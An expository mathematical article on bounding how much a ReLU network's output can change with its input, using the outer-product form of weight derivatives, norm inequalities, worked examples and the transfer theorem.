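# Bounding how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes, using the outer-product form of its derivatives

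## Networks, derivatives and norms

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each of the ten digits the image might show. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs on a set of known examples are close to the right ones. This does not establish how far the trained network's output f(x) can move when an input x moves by a small amount δ.

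The derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Ordinary training instead uses derivatives with respect to the parameters, which show which way to adjust each parameter. The two sets of derivatives share most of their factors, so the parameter derivatives can be used to bound the input derivatives. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) traces this link to the way each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters.

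An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they produced an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The finding made sensitivity an urgent concern because networks now handle perception in autonomous vehicles and in tools for reading medical scans, and because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, tests on known cases give no guarantee about untested perturbations.

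The size of δ is usually measured by its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead limits the largest change to any single entry. The argument for this choice also shows how a tiny change to the input can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the input is a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixels, and the output is a weighted sum wᵀx in which every weight is +1 or −1. If each pixel with a positive weight is raised by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and every other pixel is lowered by the same amount, no pixel visibly changes. But each change raises the output, which rises in total by 784/255, or about 3.07. The Euclidean length of δ is 28/255, about 0.11, and the length of w is 28, so their product is also 784/255. The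 derivative of a weighted sum is w, so the largest possible change in the output is the length of the derivative times the length of the step. Most of what follows tries to extend this rule to functions that are not weighted sums.

### Layers and the ReLU

A layered network alternates two operations. Set h_0 = x. Layer l takes the vector h_(l−1), multiplies it by a weight matrix W_l, adds a vector of biases b_l, and then applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to each entry separately:

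z_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l,  h_l = σ(z_l).

Each entry of h_l is the value of one unit, and W_l has one row per unit. The weights and biases together are the parameters. The last layer, L, usually has no activation function, so the output is f(x) = z_L. In a classifier, the outputs are scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. With two classes, a single output is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

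Without an activation function, a stack of matrix multiplications would amount to a single matrix multiplication. The activation function used throughout is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). A unit that receives a positive number passes it on unchanged and is "on"; one that receives a negative number outputs zero and is "off". The slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The slope is undefined at exactly zero, where software usually sets it to 0. As long as no unit switches between on and off, a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the arithmetic of the 784 pixels applies to it unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers chose units that behave very linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that this same linearity makes the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

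A network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output is small enough to work out by hand, and it can carry most of the ideas to come. Because it has a single layer of units, the subscripts on z and h in this example count units and not layers. The three units receive

z₁ = x₁,  z₂ = 2x₂,  z₃ = x₁ − 3.05,

and the output is

f = h₁ − h₂ + 100h₃,

whose sign is the predicted class. In matrix form W_1 has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), the biases are b_1 = (0, 0, −3.05), and the output layer has W_2 = (1, −1, 100) and a single bias, b_2 = 0.

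Let the input be x = (3, 4). Then z₁ = 3, z₂ = 8 and z₃ = −0.05. The first two units are on and output 3 and 8, while the third is off and outputs 0. The network's output is f(x) = 3 − 8 + 100 · 0 = −5, so it assigns x to the negative class.

### Two Jacobians

For a function with several inputs and several outputs, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. Grosse (2022), in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of lecture slides on the training of neural networks, introduces it through the approximation it provides:

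f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇ₓf(x) δ + o(‖δ‖).

Here ∇ₓf is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and o(‖δ‖) is an error that shrinks faster than ‖δ‖. To first order, the output changes by ∇ₓf(x) δ. The formula doesn't specify how small δ must be for the error to be negligible. A guarantee for every δ up to a given size requires control of the derivative over a whole region, and Lipschitz constants and certificates are used for such guarantees.

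The chain rule yields the input Jacobian, since a network is a chain of simple steps and the Jacobian of a chain is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. There are only two sorts of step. Multiplying by W_l and adding b_l has the Jacobian W_l. Applying σ entry by entry has a diagonal Jacobian, D_l, with the slopes σ′(z_l) down the diagonal, because each output of that step depends on one input only. Multiplying them in order gives

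∇ₓf = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D_1 W_1.

*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses the same diagonal matrices to write gradients with respect to both weights and inputs. In a ReLU network, their diagonal entries are all ones and zeros, and each zero removes every path from input to output through the corresponding inactive unit.

Matrix multiplication allows the product to start from either end. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind nearly all training of neural networks, starts from the output. Let J_l, the backward signal at layer l, be the derivative of the outputs with respect to z_l, the layer's values before the activation function. At the last layer the outputs are z_L itself, so J_L is the identity matrix. Each earlier backward signal follows from the one after it:

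J_l = J_(l+1) W_(l+1) D_l.

Multiplying J_1 by W_1 gives the derivative with respect to the input, ∇ₓf = J_1 W_1. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive this recursion for the loss used in training, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Each layer's error term is a weighted sum of the next layer's error terms, multiplied by the slope of the activation function. The backward signal J_l is the same quantity computed for the outputs instead of the loss.

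The order affects the amount of computation. With one output, J_l is a single row, so every step of the recursion multiplies a row by a matrix instead of multiplying two matrices. Grosse's rule of thumb is that such a pass takes between one and two times as much computation as evaluating f, though it requires keeping every layer's values in memory. A network with a thousand outputs needs a thousand such passes for its full input Jacobian, one per row. Programs therefore seldom build the whole matrix, and a bound that avoids building it is useful.

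The parameter Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights and biases. The part for one layer's weight matrix is called that layer's weight derivative. A bias enters z_l with coefficient 1, so the derivative with respect to b_l is the backward signal J_l. A weight enters z_l multiplied by one entry of the layer's incoming vector, so for a single output the weight derivative is the outer product of the backward signal and that vector.

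In the example the third unit is off, so D_1 has the diagonal (1, 1, 0). The backward signal is J_1 = W_2 D_1 = (1, −1, 0), and the input Jacobian is

∇ₓf = J_1 W_1 = (1, −2).

We can check this by adding 0.01 to both inputs. The Jacobian predicts a change of 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and the network's output is 3.01 − 8.02 = −5.01, down from −5. The two agree exactly because no unit has switched. Even in this small network, the parameter Jacobian has thirteen entries, compared with two in the input Jacobian. They correspond to six weights and three biases in the first layer, and three weights and one bias in the second. Modern networks can have billions of parameters.

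### Measuring the size of a matrix

When f has one output, its input Jacobian is a single row, and its size is the row's Euclidean length; in the example, ‖(1, −2)‖ = √5 ≈ 2.24. When f has several outputs, the Jacobian's size can be measured in more than one sensible way. The survey *Unitarily invariant norms* (Garcia, Mashreghi and colleagues, 2026) opens with the two norms that matter here.

The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector, which is the maximum of ‖Av‖ over all vectors v of length 1. It follows that ‖Av‖ ≤ ‖A‖₂‖v‖ for every v. When A is the Jacobian ∇ₓf, this means that a short step δ in the input moves the output by at most about ‖∇ₓf‖₂‖δ‖. Applying B and then A stretches a vector by at most the product of their two factors, so ‖AB‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖₂‖B‖₂.

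The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F treats the matrix A as one long list of entries and is the square root of the sum of their squares. It can be computed in one pass over the entries, whereas the spectral norm requires a search for the direction that A stretches most.

The singular values of A, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, connect the two. Bandeira and colleagues show that the spectral norm equals the largest singular value, and that the Frobenius norm equals the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of A, which is also the number of its rows that are linearly independent. A sum of squares is at least as large as its largest term, and at most the largest term times the number of nonzero terms. Taking square roots,

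‖A‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖_F ≤ √rank(A) · ‖A‖₂.

The right-hand inequality is a standard step in proofs about low-rank matrices, for instance in *Linear-Sample Learning of Low-Rank Distributions* (2020), because it limits how much a bound loosens when a proof switches norms. The two norms are equal when the rank is one. This is the case for every outer product and for the input Jacobian of any network with a single output, since that Jacobian has only one row. If a Jacobian has a thousand independent rows, its Frobenius norm can be up to about 32 times its spectral norm.

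For the first weight matrix of the example, W_1ᵀW_1 is diagonal with entries 2 and 4, so the singular values of W_1 are 2 and √2. Its spectral norm is 2, which it reaches on steps along x₂. Its Frobenius norm is √6, about 2.45, whether computed from the squared singular values (4 + 2) or the squared entries (1 + 4 + 1). This lies between the spectral norm and the upper limit of √2 · 2, about 2.83.

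One further inequality does most of the work in bounding a network's derivative, because that derivative is a product of matrices:

‖AB‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_F ‖B‖₂.

Each row of AB is the matching row of A multiplied by B, so its length is at most ‖B‖₂ times the length of that row of A. (Multiplying a row by B is the same as applying Bᵀ to a column, and Bᵀ has the same singular values as B.) Squaring these bounds, summing over the rows and taking the square root gives ‖AB‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_F‖B‖₂. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) applies the same argument to columns to prove ‖AB‖_F ≤ ‖A‖₂‖B‖_F, then transposes to get the first inequality.

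The inequality also holds with ‖B‖_F in place of ‖B‖₂, but the resulting bound can be much looser. If B is the 784 × 784 identity matrix, its spectral norm is 1, so the original inequality gives ‖A‖_F, which is exact. Its Frobenius norm is 28, so the looser version gives a bound 28 times too large. Even the original inequality can be loose. If A responds only to the first coordinate, and B sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the product is zero but neither norm on the right-hand side is. How tight the inequality is for a particular network depends on whether A responds to the directions that B stretches most, which can't be determined from the norms alone.

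## Why weight derivatives are outer products, and how they bound the input derivative

Take one output, f_k, and one weight, the entry of W_l in row i and column j. Raising this weight by a small amount ε raises entry i of z_l by ε times entry j of the incoming vector h_(l−1), and leaves the rest of z_l alone. The backward signal J_l converts that change into a change in the output, so by the chain rule,

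∂f_k/∂(W_l)_ij = (J_l)_ki · (h_(l−1))_j.

The first factor depends only on the row of the weight and the second only on its column. Arranging the derivatives in the same shape as W_l gives an outer product:

∂f_k/∂W_l = (row k of J_l)ᵀ h_(l−1)ᵀ.

In the running example, J_1 = (1, −1, 0) and x = (3, 4), so the weight derivative of the first layer has the rows (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (0, 0). The weight from x₂ to the second unit is 2. Raising it to 2.01 raises z₂ from 8 to 8.04 and lowers the output by 0.04. The output therefore changes by −4 times the change in the weight, which matches the second entry of the second row.

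The same identity holds for the training loss, with the derivative of the loss with respect to z_l in place of a row of J_l. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses this form to compute the gradient of each training example separately. The argument assumes that each weight is used once per example. If a layer applies the same weights at every position of a sequence, its weight derivative is a sum of outer products, and *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the more complicated formula for its norm.

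### The norm of a weight derivative

The squared entries of an outer product uvᵀ are the products u_i²v_j², which sum to ‖u‖²‖v‖². So for a single output, the Frobenius norm of the weight derivative is the length of the backward signal times the length of the layer's input. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, used this to compute the size of each example's gradient with less work. Some training methods need these sizes to pick examples with large gradients more often, but most software returned only the total gradient over a batch. For a layer with p inputs and p units, one example's weight derivative has p² entries, but its norm can be computed from two vectors with 2p entries in total, both of which backpropagation has already computed.

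With several outputs there is one outer product per output, and we can put them into a single matrix by flattening each into a row. If we flatten row by row, the result is the Kronecker product

∂f/∂W_l = J_l ⊗ h_(l−1)ᵀ,

which replaces every entry of J_l by that entry times the whole row h_(l−1)ᵀ. Flattening column by column gives h_(l−1)ᵀ ⊗ J_l, which has the same columns in a different order. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a tutorial on approximating second derivatives, work through both conventions because the research literature flattens by columns and software by rows. Reordering columns changes neither norm, so the choice makes no difference here.

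Each entry of J_l has become a block whose squared entries sum to the square of that entry times ‖h_(l−1)‖². Adding up the blocks and taking the square root,

‖∂f/∂W_l‖_F = ‖J_l‖_F · ‖h_(l−1)‖.

The spectral norm factorises too. Adding a small matrix V to W_l changes the layer's output z_l by V h_(l−1) and, to first order, changes the network's output by J_l V h_(l−1). The length of J_l V h_(l−1) is at most ‖J_l‖₂‖V‖_F‖h_(l−1)‖, with equality when V is the outer product of the direction that J_l stretches most and the vector h_(l−1). The spectral norm ‖∂f/∂W_l‖₂ is the largest first-order change in the output per unit of ‖V‖_F, so ‖∂f/∂W_l‖₂ = ‖J_l‖₂ · ‖h_(l−1)‖.

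### From the first layer's weights to the input

The incoming vector of the first layer is x itself. So the backward signal J_1 appears in two formulas at once:

∇ₓf = J_1 W_1  and  ‖∂f/∂W_1‖_F = ‖J_1‖_F · ‖x‖.

Applying ‖AB‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_F‖B‖₂ to the first and then using the second to replace ‖J_1‖_F gives, for any x other than zero,

‖∇ₓf‖_F ≤ (‖W_1‖₂ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W_1‖_F.

Ma and Ying, in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived this first-layer inequality for networks with one output. They measured the weight derivative by its spectral norm, which equals its Frobenius norm when there is one output. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the inequality to several outputs, where the two norms can differ. The inequality also holds with both derivatives' Frobenius norms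 replaced by spectral norms, and this version bounds the worst-case stretch ‖∇ₓf‖₂ more tightly when there are several outputs.

In the running example, the squared entries of the weight derivative add up to 9 + 16 + 9 + 16 = 50, so its norm is √50 = √2 · 5 ≈ 7.07. With ‖W_1‖₂ = 2 and ‖x‖ = 5, the bound on the norm of the input gradient is (2/5) · 7.07 ≈ 2.83. The true norm is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the bound is about 26% too high.

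The inequality is useful when something is known about the weight derivatives in advance, for instance because training has kept them small. It then bounds the input derivative, which training did not directly address. For computing the sensitivity of one trained network at one input, the inequality is a poor choice, because multiplying J_1 by W_1 gives the input Jacobian exactly once J_1 is known.

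It also needs x to reach the rest of the network only through the product W_1x. Ma and Ying point out that most architectures can be written this way. A skip connection around the first layer, which adds x itself to that layer's output, breaks the pattern, because x then has a second route that bypasses W_1. Chen and colleagues handle this case by adding a separate term for the direct route. With Q for the derivative of the output with respect to the sum that the skip connection forms, their bound becomes

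‖∇ₓf‖₂ ≤ ‖Q‖₂ + (‖W_1‖₂ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W_1‖_F.

However small the weight derivative is, the first term remains.

Ma and Ying also proved versions with higher even powers in place of squares. The proof works for any power p ≥ 1, since the p-th powers of the entries of an outer product factorise in the same way. The case p = 1 matters when an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, because the largest first-order change in a single output is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. For p = 1, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W_1 replaces ‖W_1‖₂, and sums of absolute entries replace the other two norms. In the example, the absolute entries of the weight derivative sum to 14, those of x sum to 7, and the largest absolute row sum of W_1 is 2. The bound is therefore 2 · 14/7 = 4, and the true value is 1 + 2 = 3.

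### When the bound is exact

The only inequality in the derivation bounds the product J_1 W_1, so all the slack comes from that step. For a single output, the bound is exact when W_1 stretches the backward signal by the largest factor it can stretch any vector. With several outputs, the same must hold for every row of J_1.

In the example, W_1 stretches steps along x₂ by a factor of 2, and the result goes entirely to the second unit. It stretches steps along x₁ by √2, and the result goes equally to the first and third units. The backward signal (1, −1, 0) has squared length 2, which splits into three parts:

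- 1 along the second unit, which the factor of 2 turns into 4;
- 1/2 along the equal mix of the first and third units, which the factor of √2 turns into 1;
- 1/2 along the difference between the first and third units, which contributes nothing, because no input can move those two units apart.

The total is 5, the squared norm of the gradient. The bound treats all the squared length as if it were in the first part, which gives 4 · 2 = 8, the square of 2.83. If the output were −h₂ alone, the backward signal would be (0, −1, 0), and the bound and the gradient norm would both be 2.

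Bounding ‖∇ₓf‖₂ by the Frobenius norm of the weight derivative introduces another source of slack when there are several outputs because, as Chen and colleagues note, equality then also requires J_1 to have only one nonzero singular value. They measured this slack, averaged over inputs, in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. It was small compared with the slack from replacing the first layer's weight derivative with the entire parameter Jacobian, a step necessary for arguments about sharpness.

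### Using the biases instead

The bias derivative ∂f/∂b_1 is J_1 itself, so the same product gives

‖∇ₓf‖_F ≤ ‖W_1‖₂ · ‖∂f/∂b_1‖_F.

This bias version doesn't divide by ‖x‖, so it also covers x = 0, where the weight derivative vanishes and the first inequality would involve 0/0. At any other input the two bounds are equal, since both are ‖W_1‖₂‖J_1‖_F. In the example, ‖∂f/∂b_1‖ = √2, and multiplying by ‖W_1‖₂ = 2 gives 2.83 again. Goodfellow treats the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. If we likewise take the derivative with respect to weights and biases together, √(‖x‖² + 1) replaces ‖x‖ in the first inequality. In the example, the combined derivative has norm √52 and the extended input has norm √26, so the bound is again 2 · √52/√26 = 2√2.

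The choice between the versions matters when we average over many inputs, because the ‖x‖ in each weight derivative may then no longer cancel. Ma and Ying average the squared weight derivatives over the training data and divide by the smallest ‖x‖² in the set. The result depends on where we place the origin of the input space, which is a convention. If we subtract a fixed vector c from every input and add W_1c to b_1, then every z_1, every output and J_1 stay the same, but the lengths of the inputs change, and so do the weight derivatives.

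Suppose the data consist of (3, 4) and (1.4, 4.8), which both have length 5 and produce the backward signal (1, −1, 0). The averaged bound on the root-mean-square gradient norm is (2/5) · √50 = 2.83. If we subtract (3, 3) from both inputs and adjust the biases so that the network computes the same function, the inputs become (0, 1) and (−1.6, 1.8), with squared lengths 1 and 5.8. The squared norms of the weight derivatives become 2 and 11.6, which average 6.8. The smallest input length is now 1, so the bound rises to 2 · √6.8 = 5.22. The bias version of the bound is still 2.83.

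Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by bounding the average gradient norm with the root mean square of 1/‖x‖ instead of its largest value. In the example, this would give 3.99 after the shift. At a single input, the shift changes ‖x‖ and ‖∂f/∂W_1‖_F by the same factor, so the bound from the original inequality does not depend on where the origin is.

### Exchanging an input change for a weight change

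A second proof of the first-layer inequality does not use derivatives until its last step, and the earlier steps hold for changes of any size. Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ. The first layer then receives an extra W_1δ. We can produce the same effect while keeping the input at x, by adding to W_1 the rank-one matrix

U = W_1 δ xᵀ / ‖x‖².

Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², multiplying U by x gives exactly W_1δ. Therefore (W_1 + U)x = W_1(x + δ), the two versions of the network have the same z_1, and everything after the first layer is identical. Writing the first weight matrix as a second argument,

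f(x + δ; W_1) = f(x; W_1 + U).

Because U is an outer product, its norm is easy to find:

‖U‖_F = ‖W_1δ‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ ‖W_1‖₂‖δ‖ / ‖x‖.

When δ is small, the output changes by at most about ‖∂f/∂W_1‖₂ · ‖U‖_F. Dividing by ‖δ‖ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the spectral-norm version of the inequality for derivatives, which for a single output is the same as the Frobenius-norm version.

The exchange still works when a unit switches on and the Jacobian no longer predicts the output accurately. Suppose x₁ in the example moves from 3 to 3.06. The first and third units each receive an extra 0.06, which switches the third unit on with an output of 0.01. The network's output becomes 3.06 − 8 + 1 = −3.94, whereas the Jacobian at the original input predicts −4.94. The matrix U has the row (0.0072, 0.0096) for the first and third units and zeros for the second. Multiplying either nonzero row by (3, 4)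 gives 0.0216 + 0.0384 = 0.06, so the changed weights with the original input also produce −3.94. The norm of U is 0.017, below the limit of 2 · 0.06/5 = 0.024.

Ma and Ying use this exchange to extend control of the gradient from a training input to nearby inputs. (Their printed formula for U mistakenly transposes W_1.) The exchange has since appeared in research on language models, which can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an attention layer combines information from the prompt into a vector, which then goes into a small layered network. Let a be that vector without the examples and a + δ the vector with them. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that the examples have the same effect as adding Wδaᵀ/‖a‖² to the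 small network's first weight matrix W. With a skip connection, a bias must also change. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) again finds a rank-one update in a more general setting.

Dherin and colleagues also prove that no other matrix with this effect on the first layer has a Frobenius norm as small as U's. It is easy to show that none has a smaller norm. Any matrix M with Mx = W_1δ stretches x by the factor ‖W_1δ‖/‖x‖, so its spectral norm, and hence its Frobenius norm, is at least that large, and U attains this value. The exchange therefore can't be tightened by choosing a smaller weight change that matches z_1. U is also specific to the input x, since it maps every vector orthogonal to x to zero.

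*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) relates input changes to parameter changes without assuming the function has layers, so it covers far more models than the first-layer exchange. To match every input change up to length γ, it allows parameter changes up to γ times the ratio of the input Jacobian's largest singular value to the parameter Jacobian's smallest. The first-layer exchange requires only that x is not zero, whereas this argument relies on a Taylor expansion and is dependable only where the expansion's error is negligible. The ratio also grows without limit as the parameter Jacobian's smallest singular value approaches zero.

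### What tolerance to weight changes guarantees

Suppose that, at a given x, no change to W_1 with Frobenius norm up to ρ alters the predicted class. Any input change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖/‖W_1‖₂ corresponds to a matrix U with norm at most ρ, so no such δ alters the prediction either. This guarantee covers a whole ball of inputs around x and does not rely on a small-step approximation.

In this example, we can find the largest ρ exactly. Weight changes of norm up to ρ can change z_1 by any vector v of length up to ρ‖x‖ = 5ρ. With the third unit on, the output reaches zero when v₁ − v₂ + 100v₃ = 10, and the shortest such v has length 10/√10,002, which is almost exactly 0.1. So the prediction withstands every weight change smaller than ρ = 0.02, and therefore every input change shorter than 0.02 · 5/2 = 0.05. The nearest input at which the output reaches zero is about 0.099 away, so the guarantee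 is correct but covers only about half the true distance. It assumes that W_1 can stretch any input change by a factor of 2, but W_1 does this only along x₂, and the shortest input change that brings the output to zero is almost entirely along x₁.

Considering changes to the biases gives the same radius more simply. Moving x by δ is equivalent to adding W_1δ to b_1, so if the network tolerates bias changes of length up to β, it also tolerates input changes of length up to β/‖W_1‖₂. Here β is 0.1, and the radius is again 0.05.

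A network can tolerate every input change of some size and still fail under a weight change of the corresponding size, because weight changes can move z_1 in directions that input changes cannot. In the example, an input change always moves the first and third units by the same amount, while a weight change can move either one alone. Tolerance to weight changes is therefore harder to prove, and using it to show tolerance to input changes is worthwhile only if the proof is available anyway.

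One existing source of such proofs is a result that Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, use to study performance on new data. For a ReLU network with d layers and no separate biases, it limits how far the output can move when all the weight matrices change, provided each change has a spectral norm of at most 1/d times that of its matrix. If only W_1 changes, and the change is U, the limit works out as

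‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ e · ‖W_1‖₂‖W_2‖₂ … ‖W_d‖₂ · ‖δ‖,

where e ≈ 2.718, for every δ no longer than ‖x‖/d. But simply multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives the same limit without the factor e, and for δ of any length. The factor comes from allowing every layer to change at once, which an input change does not require. A detour through the weights helps only when the evidence about weights is stronger than what the layers' norms already provide.

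### Rescaling the layers

Very different weights can produce the same function. For a ReLU, max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any c > 0, so if we multiply W_1 and b_1 by c and divide W_2 by c, the output stays the same for every input. Yi and colleagues use this property to give all the layers of a network the same spectral norm. Since such a rescaling doesn't change how sensitive the network is to its input, it shouldn't change a sound measure of that sensitivity.

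The first-layer bound passes this check. Rescaling multiplies ‖W_1‖₂ by c and divides the backward signal J_1 by c. The weight derivative ∂f/∂W_1 is the outer product of J_1 and the unchanged x, so it is also divided by c, as is the bias derivative. These factors cancel in both versions of the bound. With c = 10, the example has ‖W_1‖₂ = 20 and ‖∂f/∂W_1‖_F = 0.707, and the bound is still (20/5) · 0.707 = 2.83.

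We can replace ∂f/∂W_1 with the derivatives for all the parameters, since this can only raise the bound, but the cancellation then fails. In the original example, the squared derivatives add up to 50 for the first layer's weights, 2 for its biases, 73 for the second layer's weights and 1 for its bias, for a total of 126. The bound becomes (2/5) · √126 = 4.49. After rescaling by c = 10, the second layer's inputs are ten times as large, so its weight derivatives grow tenfold, and the bound becomes 342 even though the function is the same.

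Ma and Ying acknowledge this weakness in their bounds, which use all the parameters, but argue that training does not produce such lopsided networks. For ReLU networks, a difference between matrix products formed from neighbouring layers stays nearly constant during training, which prevents one layer from growing alone. They also tracked ‖W_1‖₂ in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST. Its average rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps, 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 after 50,000. These results are reassuring about ordinary training, but they don't limit the norm in a network that someone has deliberately rescaled.

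Rescaling individual units by different factors does change the first-layer bound, and sometimes tightens it. In the example, suppose we halve the second unit's incoming weight and double its outgoing weight, then divide the third unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. The function stays the same, but W_1 now has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0), with a spectral norm of 1.005, and the backward signal is (1, −2, 0). The bound falls from 2.83 to 2.25, within half a percent of the true gradient norm. Every choice of factors gives a valid bound for the same function, so we can search for the factors that give the smallest bound. However, the best choice depends on the input. At inputs where all three units are on, the true gradient norm is 101, and these factors give a bound of about 1,005, five times the bound of 200 from the original weights.

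## Deeper layers, shared weights and batches

The first-layer inequality uses the derivatives of a single weight matrix, and including those of later layers adds little to the bound. The inequality also assumes that each weight acts only once on a given input. Image and language models apply the same weights at hundreds or thousands of positions, which can break the bound.

### Using every layer

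We can split the chain rule at any layer. A change in the input moves h_(l−1), which moves z_l, which moves the output:

∇ₓf = J_l W_l ∇ₓh_(l−1).

The last factor is the input Jacobian of the layers before layer l. For l = 1 it is the identity matrix, and we are back at ∇ₓf = J_1 W_1. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, combined the bounds from all the layers into one result, the transfer theorem. For a network of L dense layers, meaning layers in which every unit has its own weight for every entry of h_(l−1), it can be written as

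‖∇ₓf‖_F² ≤ ‖∂f/∂θ‖_F² / (T_1² + … + T_L²),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, and

T_l = √(1 + ‖h_(l−1)‖²) / (‖W_l‖₂ ‖∇ₓh_(l−1)‖₂).

The proof takes three steps. Applying ‖AB‖_F ≤ ‖A‖_F‖B‖₂ to the split chain rule gives

‖∇ₓf‖_F ≤ ‖J_l‖_F ‖W_l‖₂ ‖∇ₓh_(l−1)‖₂.

The squared norms of layer l's weight and bias derivatives are ‖J_l‖_F²‖h_(l−1)‖² and ‖J_l‖_F², which add up to ‖J_l‖_F²(1 + ‖h_(l−1)‖²). This total is at least T_l²‖∇ₓf‖_F², by the inequality for ‖J_l‖_F. Summing over the layers shows that ‖∂f/∂θ‖_F² is at least (T_1² + … + T_L²)‖∇ₓf‖_F².

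The published theorem is weaker because its T_l has an extra factor of 1/√min(d, k), where d is the number of inputs and k the number of outputs. The factor comes from the conversion to Frobenius norms, which Dherin and colleagues made at the end, after proving the bound for each layer in spectral norms. Working with Frobenius norms from the start avoids it. This improves the bound on ‖∇ₓf‖_F by a factor of √10, about 3.2, for a classifier with ten classes, and by about 32 for one with a thousand.

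Their main text also misprints h_(l−1) as h_l, though the appendix has it right. The misprinted version fails for the one-layer network f = x/2 at x = 1, whose squared input derivative is 0.25. The squared parameter derivatives are 1 for the weight and 1 for the bias, which sum to 2. With h_0 = x, T_1² is 2/0.25 = 8, and the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, which is exact. With h_1 = 1/2 instead, T_1² would be 1.25/0.0625 = 20, and the bound would be 2/20 = 0.1, which is below the true value. The misprint may come from an earlier version of the theorem in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021), where the proof uses h_i for the layers below layer i.

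Both papers prove the layer-by-layer bounds by exchanging an input change for a weight change, an idea they credit to a 2018 paper by Seong and colleagues. At a deeper layer they replace h_(l−1)(x + δ) with its linear approximation. This isn't necessary, since the weight change

U = W_l (h_(l−1)(x + δ) − h_(l−1)(x)) h_(l−1)(x)ᵀ / ‖h_(l−1)(x)‖²

reproduces the effect of δ exactly, for δ of any size, as long as h_(l−1)(x) is not zero.

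### Why the later layers add little

In the running example, with x = (3, 4), the first layer has T_1² = 26/4 = 6.5. For the second layer, h_1 = (3, 8, 0), so 1 + ‖h_1‖² = 74. The spectral norm of W_2 = (1, −1, 100) is √10,002, and that of ∇ₓh_1 is 2, so T_2² = 74/(10,002 · 4) ≈ 0.002. The squared parameter derivatives sum to 126, and the transfer theorem gives a bound of √(126/6.502) ≈ 4.40. The true norm is 2.24, and the first layer's derivatives alone gave a bound of 2.83.

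It is no accident that the bound got worse. Write β_l for the bound that layer l gives by itself, ‖J_l‖_F‖W_l‖₂‖∇ₓh_(l−1)‖₂, and a_l for the squared norm of that layer's derivatives. Then T_l² = a_l/β_l², and the theorem's bound on ‖∇ₓf‖_F² is

(a_1 + … + a_L) / (a_1/β_1² + … + a_L/β_L²).

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the β_l², so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the example, β_1 = 2.83 and β_2 = 200. When each layer's derivatives are known separately, it is therefore better to use only the best layer. The theorem is useful when only the total is known, as in arguments about sharpness.

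Dherin, Munn and Barrett observed that every layer adds a positive term to the sum of the T_l², and suggested that deeper networks may therefore be under more pressure to have small input gradients. This is right if the total parameter derivative stays fixed, but a new layer also adds its own derivatives to that total. In the example, the second layer adds 0.002 to a denominator of 6.5 and 74 to a numerator of 52.

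The bound is also circular, because for every layer after the first, T_l contains ‖∇ₓh_(l−1)‖₂, the sensitivity of the earlier layers to the input. For the last layer, this is the sensitivity of the whole network except its final matrix, which is nearly the quantity we set out to bound. In a ReLU network we can replace it with the product ‖W_1‖₂ … ‖W_(l−1)‖₂, which is at least as large, and the theorem remains true. With this replacement, if every weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and the vectors h_l all have about the same length, each T_l² is a quarter of the one before, and the first layer supplies about three quarters of the sum. At the last layer, J_L is the identity matrix, so β_L becomes √k times the product of all the spectral norms, which is a valid bound but doesn't use the derivatives.

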